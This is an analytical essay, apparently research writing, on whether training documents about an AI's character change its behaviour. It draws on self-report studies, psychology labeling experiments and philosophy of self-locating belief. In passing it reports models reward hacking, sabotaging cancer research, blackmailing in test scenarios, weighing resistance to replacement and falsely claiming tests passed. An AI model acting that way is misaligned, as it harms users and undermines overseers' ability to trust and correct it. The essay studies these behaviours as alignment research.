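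Han and colleagues conclude that current training and prompting shape what models say about their traits more than how they behave. This conclusion is probably too broad. Sycophancy is only an indirect test of agreeableness, since an agreeable assistant could be warm and considerate without changing its moral judgments to suit the user. The successful tests of behavioral self-awareness, by contrast, asked about the exact behavior the model had learned. A model could know that it writes insecure code and still be a poor judge of its own personality.

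### Reported motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a closer connection by asking about particular tasks. Five models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each one. Explaining code tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion low ones. Ratings given before a task had an average correlation of 0.33 with another model's assessment of overall performance. Ratings given afterwards had a correlation of 0.41, perhaps because the model could then take its own answer into account.

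The ratings also predicted the models' choices. In separate sessions, the team offered a model each pair of tasks twice and had it carry out the task it picked each time. When a model chose the same task both times, it had earlier rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The ratings were not in the prompt when the model chose, so it could not have been trying to stay consistent with them.

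The content of the task may explain both what a model says about its motivation and how well it performs. A model can't count to a billion in a reply, so it would perform badly at that task whatever motivation it had reported. Differences between types of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

Nahum and colleagues then kept the tasks the same and changed how the prompt presented them. Calling a task meaningless lowered the models' ratings of their motivation and led them to write shorter, worse answers. But the prompt could have caused both changes directly, without the lower motivation affecting the answers. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task. However, prompts meant to motivate the models did not consistently improve their performance. If the reported motivation drove performance, raising it should have led to more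 reliable gains.

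## Self-concept and behavior in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this more directly in people by telling them what sort of person they are, or asking them to predict what they will do, and later observing their behavior. Because the experimenter controls who gets the description, a later difference in behavior is harder to attribute to a trait that people already had and were only reporting.

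### Tidy children and generous donors

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to get fifth graders to stop littering. Adults repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy people, and another that they should be neat and tidy. A third group heard neither message. Calling the children tidy changed their behavior considerably more than urging them to be tidy.

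*Attribution in Action* (2013), a blog's secondhand account, describes how researchers handed out wrapped candies before recess and counted the wrappers left behind, most of which were on the floor. Over the next two weeks, the principal remarked on how neat the room was, the custodian left a note on the blackboard calling the class the neatest in the school, and the teacher made similar comments. These compliments were not very accurate when they began, but in a second count, many more wrappers were in the waste can. The adults did not demonstrate tidying up or reward particular acts. They made the same claim in several ways, much as researchers reword a description for a model.

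A second experiment, according to the same account, tested arithmetic in second graders who started at about 15 correct answers out of 20. Children who heard remarks such as "You really work hard in math" averaged 17.5 after eight days and 17.8 two weeks later. Those whose teachers said that they should be good at math scored 15.5 and then 15.0, and those praised for their work scored 16 both times. Miller and colleagues suggest that urging often fails because it implies something negative. A child told that she should be tidy can infer that she isn't. If they are right, the study compared flattering descriptions with unflattering ones as much as it compared description with persuasion.

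Children have strong reasons to please a teacher, but Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested mostly adult women who heard a label only once, from a stranger. A canvasser for the Heart Association went door to door in New Haven, Connecticut, and told some donors, chosen at random, that they were generous. She told some of those who refused that they were uncharitable. One to two weeks later, a second canvasser, who didn't know what anyone had been told, asked for money for people with multiple sclerosis. In total, 153 people spoke with both canvassers.

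Donors who were told they were generous gave an average of 70 cents the second time, compared with 41 cents for other donors. Among people who had refused the first time, those who were told they were uncharitable gave an average of 23 cents, compared with 33 cents for the rest, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Uneven dropout weakens the result for donors. The second canvasser failed to reach 38% of the donors who had heard the label but only 17% of the rest. Kraut assumed that the label would not affect who was at home, which is plausible. Of the donors the canvasser reached, 62% of the labeled group and 47% of the others gave something. But if none of the missing donors would have given, those shares would fall to about 38% and 39%, and the difference would disappear.

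### Predicting one's own behavior

People can also supply the description themselves. In an experiment S. J. Sherman published in 1980, researchers asked people whether they would agree to collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours, and 49% said they would. When researchers later asked people to do it, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. Sherman called such mistaken predictions "self-erasing" because making them brought people's behavior closer to what they had predicted.

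Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, summarize that experiment and report two of their own. On the eve of the 1984 presidential election, they telephoned 60 students who said they had registered to vote at their university. All 32 who were asked to predict whether they would vote said yes. Leaving out four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere, 87% of this group voted, compared with 62% of the students who made no prediction. The difference was barely statistically significant by the usual test and just short of significant by a stricter version. In a similar experiment on registering to vote, the difference was about 12 percentage points and could easily have been chance.

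The callers also asked students who predicted that they would vote to give their most important reason for voting. Thinking of a reason might have motivated them more than the prediction did. When a document tells a model both what it does and why, it is similarly unclear which part has more effect on the model's behavior.

Later researchers call this the question-behavior effect. Meta-analyses published in 2015 and 2016 put its average size between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, and some found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Sherman's difference of 27 percentage points is well above that range. *Walking the walk*, a study of pledges by young voters, describes the more recent evidence on voting as mixed.

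### "To be a voter" or "to vote"

In a much-cited paper, *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) varied only the grammar of the ten questions in a survey. For example, they asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" in the coming election and others how important it was "to vote". The idea was that the noun presents voting as part of who someone is. In a preliminary experiment with 34 people, the noun raised interest in registering from 3.4 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Two further experiments used official records to check who had voted.

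In *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison by telephone with a much larger sample.

| Experiment | People | Turnout after "voter" | Turnout after "vote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues, California, 2008 presidential election | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Bryan and colleagues, New Jersey, 2009 election for governor | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
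| Gerber and colleagues, primaries in three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |

The California percentages are consistent with 42 of 44 people voting in one group and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six. In The Monkey Cage's *Fourteen magic words* (2011), Bryan's team said its samples were ample by the standards of psychology and that the New Jersey experiment had reproduced the effect. But Good Authority noted that the experiments seem to have had no control group, so they could not show whether either wording raised turnout above its usual level.

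Gerber's team added a control call about trips to the grocery store. After adjustment for differences between the groups, turnout was 0.9 percentage points higher with the noun wording than with the control call, and 1.3 points higher with the verb wording than with the control call. Neither difference was statistically significant. A short message saying that many people were expected to vote raised turnout by a statistically significant 2.1 points.

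On seven of the ten questions, people who heard the noun gave more positive answers about taking part in the election than those who heard the verb, but they were no more likely to vote. In Han's experiments, personas similarly changed the models' self-reports much more than their behavior.

Differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results. Gerber's team called people up to four days before a low-turnout primary, whereas Bryan's participants completed an online survey the day before or the morning of a more prominent election. Among the 885 people who finished Gerber's survey the day before the primary, the noun's estimated advantage was still just 0.2 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Bryan's team replied that the wording can matter only when an election makes being a voter feel important.

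The dispute continued for several years. *Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions Priming a Social Identity as a Voter* (2018) reported a second large replication, and neither replication found an effect, even where elections were competitive. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argued that researchers repeating a study have so many choices in design and analysis that they can easily miss a real effect. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) reported another null result, from a replication meant to be psychologically closer to the original. Flexible analysis can also produce false positives, which are more likely to look impressive in small samples, so the large studies are the better guide here.

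Appeals to identity can change behavior. J-PAL's *Identity in Charitable Giving in the United States* covers two mail experiments, with 17,061 and 41,104 prospective donors. The American Red Cross received more donations when its letters reminded people that they had given before or that they belonged to a local community. These reminders were true, unlike the compliments to the fifth graders, and reminders of past giving worked better on more regular donors, who had more evidence for them.

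### Explanations that include a desire

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often learn what they are like as an observer would, by noticing what they do and under what circumstances. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (Burger and Caldwell, 2003) tested this by asking people to sign a petition about homelessness. Some received a dollar for signing, which gave them another explanation for having signed. They were less likely to see themselves as altruistic than people who signed without being paid, and two days later they were also less likely to agree to help with a food drive.

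People don't always draw such conclusions unaided. Among Kraut's participants who heard no label, the amount given to the first charity barely correlated with the amount given to the second. Kraut suggests that a label might work by making people notice their own behavior and then form a view of themselves from it.

Bem's theory explains, without mentioning desire, how people come to believe things about themselves. It is less able to explain why someone who believes she is generous would then give. A Humean can easily explain this, because "generous" describes what a person wants as well as what she does. Someone who learns that she is generous may be learning that she already cares about sick people, and this desire can motivate her to give. But the description "I answer in German" doesn't imply any such desire.

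Other explanations start with a desire. In William Swann's self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their self-image is unflattering, partly because this makes other people's responses easier to predict. The philosopher J. David Velleman draws on research of this kind in his account of intention. In consistency theories, which were heavily influenced by Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable to act against their self-concept and try to avoid the discomfort.

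A wish for approval could explain many of the results more simply than the theories of consistency, since people admire tidiness, charity and voting. Someone who wants approval should give more after being called uncharitable, to repair the impression, while someone who accepts the label and acts consistently with it should give less. Kraut's participants gave less, but the difference was too small to show which explanation is right.

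Bryan and colleagues explain their voting results by saying that people seek "valued personal identities", so their explanation also depends on a desire. A member of the team told National Geographic that the noun has to name an identity people want, and that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" don't seem desirable enough. The researchers had also tried to discourage waste with the term "energy hog", but hadn't yet succeeded. If believing a description were enough to produce the behavior, it's unclear why people would also have to like the description.

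Sherman's explanation relies least on desire. He thought that when people predict an action, they imagine doing it and connect it with reasons for doing it, which makes them more likely to do it. But those reasons would presumably appeal to things they already cared about. Nearly all of these experiments used behavior that most people already had some wish to engage in, so they can't show that a belief changed anyone's behavior without a desire.

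### How far the comparison with models goes

These psychologists studied people, so their explanations may not apply to language models. Training on descriptions resembles labeling more than self-prediction, because someone else supplies the description. But a teacher addresses the child directly, while a document may only mention an AI by name, so a model could learn what that AI does without connecting the description to its own replies.

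People can also reject a description. Kraut suspects that some of his participants defended themselves against the unflattering label, and they had a lifetime of memories they could use to dispute it. A model has no comparable memories and cannot prevent an update to its parameters. However, Krasheninnikov's experiments show that it can learn to rely less on some sources than on others.

Models may also be more receptive to unflattering descriptions. In Hu's most capable model, documents saying that Claude always reward hacks had a larger effect than documents saying that it never does, whereas in Kraut's study of people, the flattering label had the clearer effect. A wish for approval would help explain Kraut's result, but not why a model would cheat more. The contrast is tentative because Hu's study had more "always" documents than "never" documents, and OpenAI found no harm from descriptions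 of misaligned AI in more realistic tests.

Descriptions of people also compete with different things than descriptions of models do. Giving to charity costs money, voting takes time, and an honest tax return can be expensive. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* reports an experiment in Guatemala in which some taxpayers filing online had to choose between "I am an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" and a statement about being busy and declaring quickly. None of the experiment's prompts for honesty had a clear effect. A model has nothing obvious to lose by answering in German, but demonstrations can still outweigh a description, as they did when Meinke and Evans's models kept refusing to give medical advice. A person who doesn't act on a label may have had a stronger desire to do otherwise, but a trained habit could explain the models' refusals without any such desire.

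How long the effects last in people and in models is also hard to compare. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the study of schoolchildren, shows the last tests several weeks after the first, and Kraut's second canvasser came within two weeks. A label might last longer than that, because a child who throws away a wrapper gains new evidence that she is tidy. A model's parameters don't change between training runs, so what it has learned doesn't fade with time, though later training can weaken it, as happened with the documents about Claude. A model also doesn't normally carry evidence about its own behavior from one conversation to the next.

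Within a conversation, however, a model can read its earlier replies, so self-perception theory may help explain its behavior. If Marks and colleagues are right, one misaligned reply makes another more likely because it is evidence about the assistant's character. Bem described a similar process in people, who act, draw a conclusion about themselves from the act, and then act on that conclusion. In a model, this process doesn't require discomfort or a wish for approval.

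The comparison also suggests an experiment. Burger and Caldwell's participants drew a weaker conclusion about themselves when they had another explanation for what they had done. A researcher could get the same misaligned reply from two copies of a model, with only one copy's prompt ordering it, then withdraw the order and ask both an unrelated question. If the model infers its character from its behavior, the copy that was following an order should misbehave less on the new question.

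## From knowing about an AI to acting as that AI

A model that has read about Claude won't necessarily apply what it learned to its own replies. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with a story about amnesia. Brad Pitt wakes up with no memory of who he is and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

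He lacks a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. Berglund's team requires such knowledge for what it calls situational awareness. A situationally aware model knows in detail how developers build and test models of its kind, can recognize which stage of that process it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. Without that last piece of knowledge, a model could know how models like it can pass a safety test but not use that knowledge when it took the test.

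Philosophers have told stories like this for decades. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells one from 1968, in which Hector-Neri Castañeda imagined a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. The best-known case doesn't involve amnesia.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail kept getting thicker. Then he realized he was that shopper. He stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

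Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and he argues that no substitute for "I" explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Longer descriptions of him have the same problem. Words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where, are called indexicals. Perry calls "I" essential here because the explanation fails without it.

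Having a belief about the right person isn't enough either. Suppose Perry sees his own reflection in mirrors at the ends of the counter and takes it for the shopper he is chasing. He can point and say, truly, "He is making a mess." That belief is about himself, but it makes him speed up.

Perry's solution is to distinguish the state a believer is in from what she believes by being in it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, although each believes something about a different person. That shared state explains why each of them checks her own cart.

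This is all consistent with the Humean theory. Perry says that the state leads people to check their carts "given normal desires", and a shopper who enjoyed leaving trails of sugar would keep walking. In another of his examples, a professor who wants to be on time for a noon meeting sits in his office until he realizes that it is noon. He had the desire all along, and a new belief about the time got him moving. So if a model suddenly changed its behavior on learning that it was Claude, that alone wouldn't show that the belief had motivated the change without a desire.

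### The two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who live in the same world and know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so what they don't know can't be a proposition.

Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. He treats a proposition p as the set of possible worlds where it holds, and a property as the set of possible beings that have it. Every proposition then has a matching property:

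F_p = {x : x lives in a world that belongs to p}

Believing a proposition p means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where p is true. Living on the tallest mountain is also a property, but no proposition matches it, because one god has it and the other, in the same world, does not. A god can still ascribe it to himself.

Lewis didn't discuss language models, but his distinction can be applied to one that has read about Claude. The ordinary belief is "I am in a world where Claude is honest", and the self-locating belief is "I am honest". However many documents the model reads, it may not form the second belief. Lewis borrows an example from Perry in which Rudolf Lingens, who has amnesia, is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still doesn't know who or where he is. Reading can help him only in combination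 with what he perceives, for example if he learns from the books that exactly one person is in a situation like the one he perceives, and that this person is Lingens. A language model's closest equivalent to perception is its prompt.

Lewis also discusses a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it. A model from another company that had learned to call itself Claude would be in Heimson's position. It might well behave as the documents about Claude describe, because the property it ascribes to itself affects its conduct even if the ascription is false.

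Desires can be self-locating too. Lingens wants to get out of the library himself, not just for somebody to get out. This matters for the new-desire reading because if documents gave a model only a wish that Claude be honest, that wish would give the model no reason to tell the truth itself, just as hoping that a friend will be honest doesn't give someone a reason to be honest.

### Acting without "I"

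Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires beliefs of this special kind. Suppose someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his belief that he is François. Cappelen and Dever consider the explanation complete without that belief. On their account, François ducks because he believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants this not to happen, and believes that François will escape if he ducks.

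Other people might also want François to duck, so something has to explain why he is the one who moves. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent could have an inventory of actions it can perform, and that an intention leads to action only if it matches something in the inventory. Only François can carry out the intention that François duck. They don't claim that people work this way.

Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples is closer to a language model. A robot called Robbie has a map on which he is one object among many, labeled R. To put a book on a table, his program finds the book nearest to R, brings R to it, and moves the book to the table. Nothing in Robbie represents which object he is, but his wiring ensures that instructions about R move his own limbs. Cappelen and Dever then give him goals, in the form of maps of how the world should look, and see no good reason to deny that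 he acts.

Stephan Torre objects with a case in which David's pants catch fire while Susan is watching. Both believe that David's pants are on fire, but David drops and rolls while Susan runs for the extinguisher. Torre thinks that only a difference in what they believe can explain this. Cappelen and Dever disagree, and add that even if he were right about David and Susan, it wouldn't follow that every possible action needs a first-person belief. That is fair, but it also shows that their claim is modest, because a single possible agent like Robbie is enough to make it true, and an amnesiac Brad Pitt may be nothing like Robbie.

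The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Inessential Indexical* accepts that someone can operate a fax machine without thinking about herself. Its main complaint is that the book leaves out deliberation. A person who is deliberating often has several actions she could carry out, so checking them against her inventory of possible actions can't settle which one she does. She has to choose, and what she chooses seems to be an action of her own. She can intend to play tennis, but she can't intend to perform the philosopher Saul Kripke's act of releasing his unpublished papers. At most she can intend to make him release them.

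The dispute continues. In *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever respond to a book by José Luis Bermúdez, who believes his argument for the essential "I" avoids their objections. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant.

Different language models may fit different sides of this dispute, and so may the same model on different tasks. It seems Robbie could write the line that comes after Pangolin's name. But an email agent seems much more like a person deliberating when it reads about a plan to replace "the current system", works out that it is the current system, and weighs what to do.

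### What could stand in for "I"

In the chatbot experiments, the prompt named the chatbot or its maker, so the model did not have to infer its own identity. Similarly, a scriptwriter who knows that Brad Pitt takes a daily medicine can write a scene in which he takes it without believing that she is Pitt. Berglund and colleagues themselves doubted that base models at the level of GPT-3 knew they were language models.

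A model that applied a description to itself by reasoning would need two premises:

1. Claude does φ.
2. I am Claude.
3. So I do φ.

Documents can supply the first premise. Several things might supply the second, and the simplest is a name in the prompt. A system prompt that begins "You are Claude" does slightly more than give a name, because the model has to take "you" to mean whoever speaks in the next turn.

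The chat format works more like Robbie's wiring. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the surrounding software treats whatever the model writes in the assistant's turn as the assistant's reply. If that text calls a tool, the software runs the tool. This happens whether or not the model represents the speaker as itself. Post-training can teach the model to associate the assistant's turn with a particular character, so that it answers as Claude even when nobody has mentioned the name.

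Berglund et al. note that post-training also rewards a model for accurate statements about itself. They think pretraining alone might eventually be enough for a model to learn which model it is, because a large model builds a detailed picture of the world, including language models and the companies that make them. Knowing its own identity would make that picture more precise, even if it didn't help predict the next word.

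The conclusion "I do φ" is still only a prediction. When Brad Pitt realizes who he is, he looks for the medicine because he wants to stay healthy. A model that concludes that it answers in German has no obvious desire that would play the same role. Knowing who it is would therefore remove one obstacle to acting on the description, but it would still be unclear what desire would lead the model to do so.

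### When the AI has another name

The name a model is given affects its behavior even after extensive post-training. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, with different names for the AI in the scenario. The model behaved much worse under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

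The team's explanation is that another name detaches the model from the character that safety training shaped. The model still speaks in the first person in tests like these. In a sample of reasoning from the blackmail test, it refers to "my primary goal of serving American interests", which came from the scenario. It seems to use "I" for whichever AI the prompt describes, but how well it behaves depends partly on the name.

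People who know who they are don't behave like this under another name. Brad Pitt would still take his medicine if he took a job answering phones as "Alex". The result suggests that some of what Sonnet 4 had learned about good conduct was knowledge about Claude, which it applied less reliably under another name. But a new name can also make a scenario read more like a thriller, which could bring out what the model learned from stories about dangerous AI. A follow-up test could separate these explanations by keeping the invented name and adding that the AI is Claude, working under a company alias.

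The picture of a model choosing among characters, which Marks and colleagues propose, shows why the name could limit what documents achieve. Let q be the weight the model gives to Claude as the speaker, m_C the rate of misconduct when it writes as Claude, and m_A the rate when it writes as some other AI:

misconduct = q · m_C + (1 − q) · m_A

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m_C is 5%, m_A is 60%, and q is 0.9 when the prompt says Claude and 0.2 when it gives another name. The rate is then 10.5% under the name Claude and 49% under the other name. More documents about Claude might bring m_C down to zero, which would lower these rates to 6% and 48%. To lower the renamed AI's rate much further, a developer would have to raise q or change the model's predictions about AI characters in general, as Kutasov's team tried to do with its stories.

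The team also found that, even without a dramatic scenario, models trained on documents about the constitution answered open-ended questions differently depending on whether the question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Adding high-quality demonstrations to the later training didn't remove the difference, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the Claude character.

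That inference seems reasonable, since Brad Pitt with his memory restored should give the same answer to "What does Brad Pitt think?" and "What do you think?" But some of the difference may come from the wording. A question about what Claude thinks resembles a question about a public figure, and a model might answer it as an encyclopedia would. It would help to know how much the answers differ between two wordings that both say "you".

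### Weights, conversations and characters

Brad Pitt's question has a straightforward answer once he remembers it, but the meaning of a language model's "I" is less clear. It could refer to the weights (the trained parameters, which many conversations share), one running copy of the model on particular hardware, a single conversation, or the character who speaks in it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes these to be virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not abstract models or hardware instances. One reason to favor this view is that a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing any change of partner. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the concepts useful but says Chalmers concentrates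 on the mechanics and largely sidesteps the interesting question of what we are interacting with.

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, describes a chat model as playing a role. On this view, "I" in a model's reply works like "I" in an actor's lines, and it would be a mistake to look behind the role for a speaker with the same beliefs. He illustrates this with a guessing game in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers, so it need not have settled on any object beforehand.

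Different self-descriptions fit different candidates for what a model's "I" refers to. "I have billions of parameters" is true of the weights, "I suggested that a moment ago" is true of the conversation, and "I value honesty" may be true of the character. A model can mix all three in one reply. Perry distinguishes a state from what someone believes by being in it, which suggests that this mixing affects the truth of the statements more than the model's behavior. Two copies with the same weights and the same prompt assign essentially the same probabilities to the next token, whatever their "I" refers to.

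How well the amnesia story fits depends on whether the character or the model holds the belief. If the character holds it, Sonnet 4 under another name isn't a Claude who has forgotten who he is, because the model seems to be writing somebody else. If the model holds it, it makes more sense to say that the model lacks a reliable connection between its own turn and the character it has read about.

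### Is a name enough?

The deflationary reading is that a model can act as Claude without believing that it is Claude. It has learned what kind of text goes with Claude's name, and the prompt contains that name. The chatbot experiments and the name swap both fit this account. The case of Robbie makes it more plausible that a system could function with only a label and the right wiring.

When nobody in a conversation mentions a name, the marker that opens the assistant's turn could serve as one. Cases like Lingens's are harder, because the model would have to work out from evidence which description applies to it. The test in which GPT-4o had to recognize itself as Pangolin from German replies came close to testing this, but GPT-4o only had to give a name and a description, not show any other behavior. A more demanding version would give Pangolin a second trait, such as refusing to discuss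 sports, and mention it only in documents that don't mention German. If German replies in the conversation then made the model refuse to discuss sports, with no name in the prompt, the model would have inferred an identity from its own behavior and adopted another of that identity's traits.

A defender of the deflationary reading could call that conditioning on the whole conversation instead of on a name, but then it's hard to tell what the defender still denies. Perry sorts belief states by what they lead people to say and do. Suppose a model calls itself Claude, applies new information about Claude to its own conduct, and stops when it finds evidence that it is a different model. It would have much of what Perry looks for, even if the mechanism turned out to be simple.

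The supermarket example suggests a test in which knowing its name wouldn't help a model. Suppose several copies of Claude process orders for a shop, and each receives a report that one of them, identified only by the times of its transactions, has been charging customers twice. If the copy at fault didn't connect the report with itself, it might offer to help find the culprit and keep charging customers twice. If it compared the times with its own records, stopped and issued refunds, the name "Claude" could not explain the change, because every copy has that name.

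## Is a model's self-description a belief or an aim?

Suppose the copy of Claude that has been charging customers twice does recognize itself in the report, and that it had learned from documents that it handles payments accurately. It now has records that contradict this description. We would expect it to give up the description if it was a belief, but to keep it and start charging people correctly if it was an aim. Smith's argument for the Humean theory depends on this difference in direction of fit, and researchers could use it to test what a model has learned from documents about itself.

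### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the contrast in *Intention* (1957) with a story that Frost (2012) quotes in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man shops around town from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could be identical. But suppose both include butter and the man actually bought margarine. The man's mistake is in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the word on his list to "margarine". The detective's mistake is in his record, so changing the word is the right way to fix it.

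Sentences about AI have the same ambiguity. "Claude never deceives users" could appear in a document about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, or in a report of test results. If Claude then deceives someone, Anthropic should retrain Claude in the first case and correct the report in the second. The wording is the same in both, so it doesn't settle whether a model trained on the sentence has learned something like a belief about how Claude behaves or something like an aim to behave that way.

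### Smith's test

In 1987, Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about.

A researcher could apply this to a model by letting p be "I never deceive users" and showing the model evidence that it has deceived some. The word "never" causes a difficulty, because one lie makes p permanently false. Frost raises a similar problem with the desire that a car be red now. That desire tends to disappear when someone sees that the car isn't red, though she may start to want it to be red soon. Likewise, a model that aimed at honesty could only aim not to deceive users from now on. A researcher should therefore ask the model separately about its past and its future.

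Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that Smith's test is either circular or wrong, depending on what he means by a perception. If perceiving that not-p includes believing that not-p, he has used belief to explain belief. He avoids this by speaking of a perception "with the content that not p", which someone can have without accepting it. But an experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot, dry road remains just as confident that the road is dry, so the test would wrongly imply that she doesn't believe it is. Requiring her to treat the appearance as evidence makes the test circular again, because judging that something is evidence is also a belief.

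Some of their counterexamples involve people with stubborn beliefs. Fred sees black storm clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure it won't. Jim won't let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. By Smith's test, neither man has the belief he seems to have. In another counterexample, Sue wants the 49ers to win but switches teams whenever hers starts losing, so her desire disappears when, by Smith's test, it should endure.

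A model could resemble the driver. If a researcher showed it transcripts of its own lies, it might conclude that someone had invented them as a test, and so keep its self-description. She could ask whether it thinks the transcripts are genuine, but she would then be relying on one of its beliefs to find out whether it has another. This circularity is harmless if she only wants to classify one state. Sobel and Copp consider it serious because they think Smith was trying to explain what beliefs and desires are. Lloyd Humberstone did not read Smith that way and was not worried by the circularity. However, a test that assumes the model has some beliefs can't refute the deflationary reading, on which the model has none.

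Humberstone's own theory, from 1992, explains direction of fit by what people intend about their beliefs and desires:

belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

desire: Intend(p / Wp)

B means "I believe that", W means "I want it to be the case that", and the slash means "given that". On this theory, someone who believes something intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires something intends for it to come about. Frost objects that people can be alienated from their desires. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. The theory is also circular, because an intention is itself a state that the world has to match.

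*Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory, 2012) argues that Humberstone's theory has a problem similar to Smith's, and proposes a normative account instead. Normative accounts concern what should happen, rather than what tends to happen, when a belief or desire doesn't match the world. Sobel and Copp reply to this type of account that if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some other difference between them must explain why. A researcher studying a language model would be trying to find that other difference.

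Sobel and Copp suspect that beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including what people infer from them, and that no single test separates the two. Smith's test can still be one piece of evidence among several.

### Representations that describe and direct

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations have both directions of fit, and names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. One example is a hen's food call, which indicates where there is food and brings the chicks to eat it. The call presumably leads the chicks to act directly, without their forming a belief about the food, combining it with a desire to eat, and working out where to go. Millikan thinks such representations are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because an animal can use a pure belief only if it can combine that belief with a goal.

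She also finds them in human language. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what people do and getting the child to do it. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the grammar of a prediction but works as an order. Millikan doesn't discuss language models, but a system prompt that begins "You are an honest assistant" seems to work much the same way.

In her view, intentions are probably another example, because the same state can guide what people do and let them know what they will do, so they can plan around it. The description and the direction have different contents in the hen's call (there is food here; come and eat), but the same content in an intention. They would also have the same content in a model's self-description that made itself true.

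According to Millikan, a representation's proper function determines whether it describes, directs or does both. Its proper function is, roughly, what representations of its type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into making it true. It is descriptive if whatever uses it can do its own job properly only when the representation is true.

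This can be applied to training, though doing so stretches her theory. While a model trains on documents about Claude, a state that links Claude with honesty persists because it helps the model predict the text. Making Claude honest is not yet part of the state's function. If later training rewards honest replies and the state helps produce them, it then persists partly because it makes Claude honest. A state that began as a description could acquire a directive function this way during post-training. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that documents reduced misconduct much more when demonstrations followed them, although that result has simpler explanations.

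Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that theories like Millikan's imply that all representations both describe and direct. If he is right, finding that a model's self-description does both would not show that it is special.

### Showing a model its own record

A researcher could apply Smith's test more directly by starting with a model that was trained on documents about its own honesty but sometimes misleads users. For example, it might report that a program passed tests the model never ran. She would measure how often the model misleads users and give it the figures in new conversations. In some, she would ask how it has behaved and how it will behave in future. In others, she would give it more programming tasks and check whether it misled anyone. She would keep the questions and the tasks separate because predicting one's own behavior can change it,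 at least in people.

Figures would be better than transcripts, since a model that has just read twenty examples of lying may continue the pattern. As a control, she could attribute the same figures to a different AI in some conversations. This would help separate the effect of the model learning about itself from the effect of reading about deception.

| Self-description | Conduct | What this would suggest |
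|---|---|---|
| Revised | Unchanged | A belief that doesn't affect conduct |
| Kept | More honest | An aim |
| Past revised, future kept | More honest | A belief and a separate desire, or one state with both directions of fit |
| Revised | Less honest | A belief that moves the model toward whatever it describes |
| Kept | Unchanged | A stubborn belief, a rejection of the figures, or a learned phrase |

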